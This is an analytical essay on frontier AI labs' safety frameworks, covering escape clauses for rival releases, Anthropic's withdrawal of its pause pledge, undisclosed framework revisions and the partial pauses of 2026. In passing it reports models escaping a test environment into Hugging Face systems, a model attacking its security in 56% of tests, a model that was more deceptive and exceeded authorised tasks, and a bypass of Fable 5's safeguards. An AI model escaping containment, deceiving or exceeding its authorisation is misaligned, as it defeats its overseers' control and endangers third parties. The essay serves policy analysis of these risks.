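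Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This is part of the ordinary procedure, so the special conditions don't apply. The group could approve somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI would not have to announce the change.

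### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found related terms at three other leading labs. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which preceded the April 2026 update, formally allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk relative to competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

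Meta's exception is in the definition of its threshold. The company commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but a model crosses the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta lists. If a rival releases a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model may drop back below the threshold even though it is as dangerous as before. A lab can avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's later release would not change the result.

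xAI hardly needs an exception for rivals, because it promises so little to begin with. Its August 2025 framework says that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A lab that only "may" stop can carry on whatever its competitors do. In the February 2025 version, xAI had generally written "would" where it later wrote "may".

### How twelve frameworks scored

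Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency across companies. A score of 0% meant that the framework didn't mention the matter, and 100% meant that it met the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest overall (34%), just ahead of OpenAI (33%), and the median was 18%.

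One criterion was whether the company had a policy of putting development on hold when it couldn't meet its own safeguard requirements, until it could. Nobody scored above 50%:

| Score for putting development on hold | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

xAI's "may" earned the same score as OpenAI's promise to "halt further development", although Stelling and colleagues call xAI's commitment heavily hedged, so a score of 50% does not show how firmly a lab has committed to stopping. They mostly assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not how well it would work, and they looked only at published frameworks, not at what companies do. The overall scores are even less informative about pausing, because this criterion accounts for only about 3% of the total.

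Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic earned its 50% for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which still had the pause commitment. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal obligations, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

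### A worked case

Suppose a lab finds that its newest model has crossed the most serious threshold in its policy, but the safeguards for such a model aren't ready. The next day, a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. What must the lab do?

| Policy | On Monday | From Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause scaling until the safeguards are ready | Stay paused, unless this is an "extreme emergency" |
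| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pause training of equally or more capable models until the required security is in place | It may lower the requirement and resume, if it acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay if it is clearly in the lead | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development until it has safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Stay halted at first, but it may lower the standard once it has confirmed the facts and met its conditions |
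| Meta, as assessed in 2025 | Stop development if its safeguards fail | Possibly nothing, because the model no longer "uniquely" enables the attack |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No clear duty to halt | It may cite the rival's model as a reason to release its own |
| xAI, August 2025 | It "may" shut the system down | It still "may" |

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company had to delay if it had good evidence on Monday that nobody else was close. The rival's release shows that the evidence was wrong, so the lead disappears and the duty to delay ends after one day. Because the rival has no safeguards, the scenario where all competitors are careful doesn't apply, and the rival has no better safeguards for Anthropic to copy. Anthropic could still choose to pause. If it went ahead mainly because of the rival's model, its board and the Trust would have to approve the risk report.

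OpenAI would have to stay halted for longer, at least under its written terms. Before resuming, it would need to examine the rival's model and decide that weaker safeguards on its own model wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If it judged this honestly, the halt might well continue. But a company that wanted to resume would have a decent argument, since any attacker could already use the rival's model.

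Of the policies in the table, only Anthropic's 2023 policy would clearly have kept the lab paused. The specimen clause would have too.

### Is a promise with an escape clause a promise to stop?

Critics say that a pause commitment with an escape clause isn't credible, because the lab can get out of it in exactly the circumstances that make people want one. They are largely right about the clauses that labs have written since 2024. If several labs are usually within months of each other, an exception for a careless competitor could apply most of the time, not only in emergencies. It also tends to apply when *G*, the lab's gain from going on, is largest, since stopping would then mean losing customers and researchers to the rival. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but this doesn't help much, because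 a lab that uses an exception in its framework presumably hasn't violated it.

The problem gets worse when several labs have similar exceptions. If three careful labs each promise to stay more protective than any careless rival, and a fourth releases a model with no safeguards, all three could cut their safeguards to almost nothing and still keep their promises. Each could say, perhaps correctly, that it added little to the risk, even if the three together added a lot. Stelling and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which one company's lower standards lower the baseline for everyone else.

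Labs reply that an unconditional promise could leave the least careful developer in front. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do their safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, has warned that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage when competitors take fewer precautions.

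If rivals really would race ahead, a lab has a serious reason not to promise an unconditional pause. But that doesn't show that a promise with an exception is a promise to stop, so one could accept everything Anthropic says about competition and still agree with the critics about what the clause does. Williams and Freund come close to this position. They think the competitive problem is real, but they would still rather see a lab openly drop its pause commitment than keep it and use the exception, because using the exception would reward the lab for arguing that it was adding little risk, even when that wasn't true.

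The claim that a second dangerous model adds little risk is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from the rival's unprotected model, a second model offering the same help may add little risk. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each new model is another chance for that to happen. If each of two models independently had a 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes would be 9.75%, nearly double the risk from one. Anthropic's 2024 footnote and OpenAI's clause both cover AI that can speed up AI research, where loss of control is one of the main worries, but neither explicitly draws this distinction. OpenAI could account for it by strictly applying its condition about overall risk.

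The labs' reply may justify some exception, but a much narrower one than they have now. The 2023 footnote is a better model, because in its example the catastrophe had to be imminent and AI had to help prevent it. A lab could also require an outside assessor to confirm both facts, and allow only the defensive work to continue. In the worked case, a lab with that exception would remain paused on Tuesday unless the assessor agreed that the rival's release threatened an imminent catastrophe and that the lab's own work would help prevent it.

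## Who can rewrite the promise

The scheme of Schelling's house buyer could fail if the third party agreed to cancel the bet. A lab that writes its own safety policy is, in effect, its own third party. If it can amend the policy, it can withdraw a promise without breaking it or needing an escape clause. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it followed its own amendment procedure to drop its 29-month-old promise to pause.

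### The pledge of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its safeguards. It would use tests designed to trigger while a model was still roughly a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of the dangerous level. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, training would stop while the company assessed the danger. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the danger was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level of safeguards and put that level's security measures in place.

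From the beginning, Anthropic could get out of a pause by rewriting its policy. But it expected most amendments to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. It would loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with government authorities. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and described its requirements for the next safety level as "difficult, binding constraints".

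Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the policy as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and named the commitment to pause as perhaps its most notable part.

Some employees put it more strongly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies in a 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces that exchange. It also quotes Oliver Habryka, head of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later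 order to release him, but nobody had the power to hold Anthropic to its decision in that way.

### Edits in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic first rewrote the pledge in October 2024, removing the general sentence about pausing. If a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready, the company now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. The duty to pause remained mainly as a rule against training models the company couldn't yet protect from theft. But in its change log, Anthropic described the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

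Anthropic made two more edits shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Opus 4 was the first model for which it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3.

On 31 March, the company dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for the fourth level before it first trained a model that needed the third. It had come to think that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

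On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its third-level security had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The company said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which doesn't require theft.

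That explanation may well be correct. But the company relaxed the standard about a week before it first had to comply, so outsiders never found out whether it could have met the earlier version.

### The withdrawal

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and he denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow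 down without help from regulators.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results too, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
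- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety rules.
- **Requirements that no company could meet alone.** The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

Anthropic had also considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

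Karnofsky, whose 2024 Carnegie piece set out the idea of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He thought strict commitments might make sense if there were broad political will to slow AI down. Without it, he wrote, "I fear that 'overreaching' can be costly". He accepted that a lone pause might be right in some future situation, but he doubted that anyone could specify that situation in advance. A company that tried might bind itself to a very expensive pause that did no good.

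Ambiguous tests are a good reason to write better triggers or to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, but not to drop the pause. The difficulty of building safeguards isn't a sufficient reason by itself either, since a promise to pause exists for the case where a lab can't build them in time. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on Kaplan's premise that stopping alone would help nobody. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and under its policy at the time, their behaviour was not an excuse. By the company's account, the change was mainly in its expectation that governments would step in before the promise became hard to keep. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like".

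### Was there ever a promise?

Some of the people involved now doubt that Anthropic had made a unilateral promise. Karnofsky called the change a move away from "implied unilateral commitments". Williams and Freund quote this phrase and note that others think the commitment was stronger than that.

The best evidence that Anthropic made a real promise is in its own documents. The company wrote "we commit to pause" in bold type and told the British government that it was acting unilaterally. As late as May 2025, the opening of its policy described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

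The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic said when it announced the policy in 2023 that the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that from October 2024 the footnote about careless rivals made the safeguards conditional. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change. Hubinger has defended his old comments on similar grounds, saying he claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

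I think both sides read the texts accurately but are answering different questions. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and it's hard to read the policy any other way. Although it didn't promise to keep that promise in force, a reader who saw the words "incremental" and "extreme emergency" had good reason to expect that the board wouldn't use its power to amend the policy to delete its central commitment.

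Thomas concedes that the early text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than version 3.0 does. He says this showed poor judgement and deserves criticism, although he considers Hubinger's comments a bad example of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation.

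According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. The public learned of the change in February 2026. So for about a year, employees could judge much better than outsiders how long the promise was likely to last.

### How often labs announce what they change

Anthropic at least withdrew the pledge in public. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often labs disclose such changes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from the seven developers that had published more than one. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the developer had strengthened it, weakened it, moved it to another document or dropped it. A change counted only if it altered substance, such as the threshold, the strength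 of the obligation or the consequence of crossing a line. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, the 230 make up just under half of the total.

Companies published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 changes. (The other four were all xAI's, and xAI published no accounts.) Here is how those changes came out:

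| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The general subject, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's figure that 64% of changes were "silent" combines the bottom two rows. By that measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings count as silent. The gap nearly disappears (33% against 30%) if only the bottom row counts, which covers changes that companies left out altogether. Most of the gap comes from changes that companies described only vaguely, which made up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

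Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The other coders were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account was clear or vague. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the 64% figure barely changed, but the 30% figure was down from 53%. Zhu draws no conclusions about motive, because the people who write change logs may simply be more excited about what they have added.

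Zhu classed Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause as an announced weakening. That is fair but slightly generous, because the announcement promised "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never used the word "pause". Kaplan and Karnofsky told readers about the withdrawal plainly. Version 3.0 made 86 substantive changes, including the withdrawal, and 27 of them went entirely unmentioned. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but not of this one, its largest.

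By contrast, Zhu classed the October 2024 change to the pause sentence as silent. Zhu's comparison is a little harsh, because it compares the old sentence with the new text on interim measures rather than with the narrower pause rule that survived. But a reader who relied on the change log would not have known that the sentence was gone.

### Three options for a lab that has changed its mind

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had three options once it no longer intended to pause alone. It could keep the pledge, pause, and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the pledge and later use the escape clause, which would reward it for playing down the risk from its own models. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and replace it with other measures.

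They prefer the third, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also think it has drawbacks. The pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and other companies may now treat Anthropic's decision as permission to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they think the public lost less than it seemed to.

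Mowshowitz and Habryka agree that dropping an unworkable promise was better than pretending to keep it, but they add that Anthropic should still face consequences for having made it. Those consequences matter for future promises as well as for fairness. In the invented figures used earlier, a lab with a clear trigger and no escape clause stopped because it expected a $10.8bn penalty for breaking its word, against a $10bn gain from going on. If the same lab could withdraw the promise openly and lose only $3bn in goodwill, it would withdraw, go on, and come out $7bn ahead. Because a lab can choose the least costly way out of a promise, a heavy penalty for breach achieves very little if observers forgive every candid withdrawal.

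The three options also leave out at least one other. Anthropic could have announced that the pledge would end on a later date and stayed bound by it until then.

### Making a promise harder to rewrite

Under Anthropic's current policy, dated July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in its change log. The board can therefore overrule the Trust's objections, and the public may get no advance notice. The Trust has firmer powers elsewhere. Since April 2026, for example, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers. But the board could also remove that power by amending the policy, after consulting the Trust.

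The law adds little delay when a company rewrites its framework. As Zhu explains, California requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a change log. Zhu would also require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. That would make it much harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed, but the company could still weaken any part of it.

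Three stricter rules would constrain the change itself. The table applies each to two of Anthropic's amendments, using a hypothetical notice period of 90 days.

| Rule for weakening a commitment | Security edit, 14 May 2025 | Withdrawal of the pause, 24 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's actual rule | In force eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out | In force the same day |
| 90 days' public notice | In force on 12 August, so Opus 4 must meet the old standard or wait | The pledge binds until 25 May |
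| Consent of an outside body | The body must accept the company's reasoning about insiders | The body must agree that the pledge should go |
| No weakening once a trigger is near | Blocked, because the company was about to apply the standard for the first time | Depends on the definition of "near" |

Advance notice is the mildest of these options. It leaves the lab free to change its mind, but gives employees, customers and legislators time to respond while the old promise still holds. Anthropic could easily have given notice in 2026, since it had been discussing the change internally for a year. Requiring an outsider's consent is much stronger, though the outsider may be wrong or come under pressure.

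The third rule needs a definition of "near". Anthropic's 2023 policy suggests one, because it required the company to forecast before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. A lab could agree not to weaken any relevant commitment once that forecast passed, say, 10%. Whether Anthropic was near the next thresholds in February 2026 would have been debatable. Karnofsky wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, while Anthropic presented changing the policy before reaching them as a virtue. An early withdrawal is more honest than a last-minute one, but a freeze that starts only near the trigger would encourage labs to withdraw early.

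Karnofsky's main objection would probably be that these rules make bad commitments harder to fix. He found the process for version 3.0 too slow and wanted future changes to be somewhat easier. The objection is strong when a rule turns out to be harmful, such as a security requirement that diverts staff from a more serious threat. But the stricter rules need to apply only to changes that weaken a commitment, and an outside body could approve an urgent correction before the notice period ends.

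Any such rule would also have to cover changes to itself. Otherwise, the board could delete the notice requirement and then drop the pledge without notice. Even a rule that covers itself is only a company policy, and the board could ignore it unless a regulator, a party to a contract or some other outsider could enforce it.

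## Pauses that labs have made, and what they delayed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work, citing safety, but neither stopped building frontier models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both labs' precautions and added that "neither is stopping". People used the word "pause" that year for everything from a late product launch to a two-week break in one kind of training, so it helps to specify what stopped and what continued in each episode.

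### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's first stop followed an incident it disclosed in July. Some of its models had broken out of their test environment and into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then went through the remaining jobs one at a time.

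OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, staff hardened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. OpenAI gave no start or end date in its statements, but later said that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. It did not announce a halt to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

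So the two-week pause seems to have been a response to the incident, which didn't involve Astra, rather than to the 7 August finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI responded to that finding by pausing only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. Eleven days later, a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting to move to the more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first.

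OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The run was for future versions of Astra, and on 18 August OpenAI was still waiting for more evidence of alignment before resuming it. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The hold lasted at least ten days, and probably several weeks if it began at the same time as the other pauses.

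OpenAI said it restarted because new safety and security requirements were in place. It also published encouraging results for Astra. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI didn't say whether these results were the evidence it had been waiting for.

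OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. That was 27 days after the first warning and two days after OpenAI declared the model Critical. That Sunday, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, OpenAI revealed an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, that had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The August stops may have delayed that model too, but evidently not by much.

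OpenAI made all these decisions itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

### Did OpenAI do what its framework said?

Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, and linked the pause to the company's promise to stop at Critical. What the company did was a good deal narrower than what it had promised:

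| | Preparedness Framework | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the halt | A model reaches Critical | The Hugging Face incident, then a finding that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical |
| What stops | Further development of the model | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning, the largest planned run, and Astra work below the new security standard |
| What continues | Presumably only work on safeguards | Smaller-scale training, and Astra training and tests that met the standard |
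| What ends the halt | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI's judgment, job by job; the largest run restarted four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical |

OpenAI has a decent defence based on the framework's wording. The framework calls for a halt when a model *is* Critical, and OpenAI reached that conclusion only on 1 September, in the same announcement that approved Astra's safeguards. It therefore never officially had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards. On this reading, the August restrictions went further than the framework required, because OpenAI imposed them when it only suspected that the model was Critical.

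But any lab that finishes its safeguards before its assessment could use this defence. I don't think OpenAI dragged out the assessment on purpose, since it had good reason to doubt its first test and built a new one. However, some training of Astra continued in the meantime, and the model turned out to be over the threshold. This fell short of "halt further development" if that phrase is read as a promise to stop until the question was settled.

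A few weeks later, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

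OpenAI delayed a model in August until it had better protections around it, but in September it abandoned a release because of the model's own behaviour. The September decision was about a product and had nothing to do with the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. It doesn't show that OpenAI stopped training models of that kind, and the arrival of GPT-6.2 so soon afterwards suggests that it didn't.

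### Anthropic's restricted releases

Anthropic spent most of the year restricting who could use its models, which did not require it to stop training any. In April, it unveiled Claude Mythos but said it couldn't offer the model to the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a version with guardrails that make such attacks difficult, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026).

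The US government forced the year's most abrupt stop on Anthropic by imposing export controls after somebody found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By 16 June, days after the model came out, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) was describing a "White House shutdown". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned at the start of July, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The episode is evidence of what a government can do to a lab, but it provides very little evidence about whether the lab would stop voluntarily.

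When OpenAI announced its pauses in August, Anthropic had just concluded in a 186-page report that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as the company followed the safeguards described there.

By late November it had changed course. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated his view that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He then disclosed several delays:

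| Measure | What stopped | What continued | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for the next model | Other research and development | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Launch delays | General release of new frontier models | Development of those models | Until filters against misuse meet a higher standard |
| Limited internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Restricted use, alongside more testing | Amodei gave no length |
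| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Safety research, and capabilities research with older models | 14 days after training, "as an experiment" |

Some of the coverage confused delaying a model's release with delaying training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to the release of a finished model, but Amodei had described a six-week delay to the start of training for the next one.

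Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he credited the delay with helping the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it didn't say how much progress would be enough.

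Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and the public learned of the pretraining delay only once it was under way, so nobody outside the company could have held it to any of this beforehand. The delay is therefore a poor example of a kept promise, but it is better evidence that a lab may still stop some of its work without a binding promise.

### Why six weeks may buy only three days

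Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland expected a 14-day waiting period, though only a third as long, to have a much larger effect if Anthropic kept it up.

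He measured how waiting periods affected two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
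| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities generally | Same estimate |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

("Takeoff" is the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The bottom row is the waiting period that Amodei recommended for legislation.)

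The difference arises because very little stops when a lab postpones a pretraining run. Its researchers keep finding better methods with help from its existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they found in November and December. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, much simpler than Lifland's model, suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster once available. If it arrives six weeks late, the researchers lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. By the same logic, a pretraining delay would set a lab back far more later on, when each new model made research much faster.

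A waiting period applies to the process people worry about most, in which each model helps build a better one. Because it applies again to every new model, a 14-day wait can delay a milestone by four weeks if reaching that milestone takes several rounds of improvement.

These estimates depend on several assumptions, some of them generous to the waiting period:

- Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day version would cover every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic's pledge covers only models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic presumably decides which ones do.
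- The figure for the 14-day version assumes that Anthropic sticks with it throughout takeoff. So far the company has promised an experiment. If it tried the wait on one model and gave up, the delay would be much shorter.
- The forecasts start from a very fast baseline. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expected a SAR at some point in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. They had shortened their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

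Lifland said the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait were highly uncertain medians of wide distributions, and thought the two or three days were a slight underestimate. He and his colleagues had also warned that the November forecast, which they published in a hurry, might contain modelling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions. They want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so they had some motive to find his delay inadequate. But they described the 14-day wait as "non-negligible" and as useful practice for longer ones.

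The AI Futures model's forecast depends heavily on its assumption that AI's research judgment improves quickly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the model by assuming that one part of this judgment, the ability to tell whether a good test score reflects real value, improves at a sixth of the original speed. This change moves the forecast for TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. Both versions also treat the growth of computing power as fixed, regardless of progress.

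The model is so sensitive that I wouldn't put much weight on whether a sustained 14-day wait causes a delay of two weeks or five. The ranking of the measures seems more reliable, because it follows from what each one stops.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström used simple arithmetic to estimate the delay from Anthropic's pledge. He supposed that the point of no return was six more generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, which he considered a pitiful offer from somebody who could abandon the project altogether. He said that even this figure overstates the delay, because it assumes no progress during the waits. The pledge allows people and older models to continue capabilities research throughout.

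Delaying capabilities may not have been the point of Anthropic's six-week pause. If the company used the time to fix 18,000 security issues, it may be safer in January than it would have been in November, even if the pause puts off dangerous capabilities by only three days. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's two weeks of hardening. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about these security improvements from the length of a pause, so they need to know what the lab fixed and whether the fixes work.

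### What a partial pause says about a lab

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is *committed*, meaning that it would carry out a full halt, alone, if the danger grew too great. Suppose also that 90% of committed labs would make a partial pause like those of 2026, and that 40% of other labs would too, for reasons of their own. These numbers are all invented. Out of 100 committed labs and 100 others, 90 committed labs and 40 others would pause. So after seeing the pause, the observer should be about 69% confident (90 out of 130) that the lab is committed.

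That is a real improvement on 50%, but it still leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that the lab would carry on when it counted. As with the $1bn loss in the earlier example, much depends on how many uncommitted labs would do the same thing:

| Invented case | Committed labs that would do it | Other labs that would do it | Confidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial pause | 90% | 40% | 69% |
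| Partial pause just after an embarrassing incident | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Long halt that sacrifices a generation of products | 60% | 5% | 92% |

Partial pauses are more useful for spotting labs that won't do even the minimum than for identifying those that would go further. A lab reveals more by failing to pause when it has good reason to than by pausing. With the numbers in the top row, only 10 of the 100 committed labs would fail to pause, compared with 60 of the 100 others. If a lab doesn't pause, the observer's confidence that it is committed should therefore fall from 50% to about 14%.

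Repeated pauses should raise the observer's confidence further, but by less than if each pause were independent. A second, independent pause would raise it from 69% to about 84%. But a lab that paused once to calm its staff would probably pause again for the same reason, and in that case the second pause would add very little.

### Other reasons to stop

The 40% in the example covers every reason an uncommitted lab might have to pause. At least four such reasons existed in 2026.

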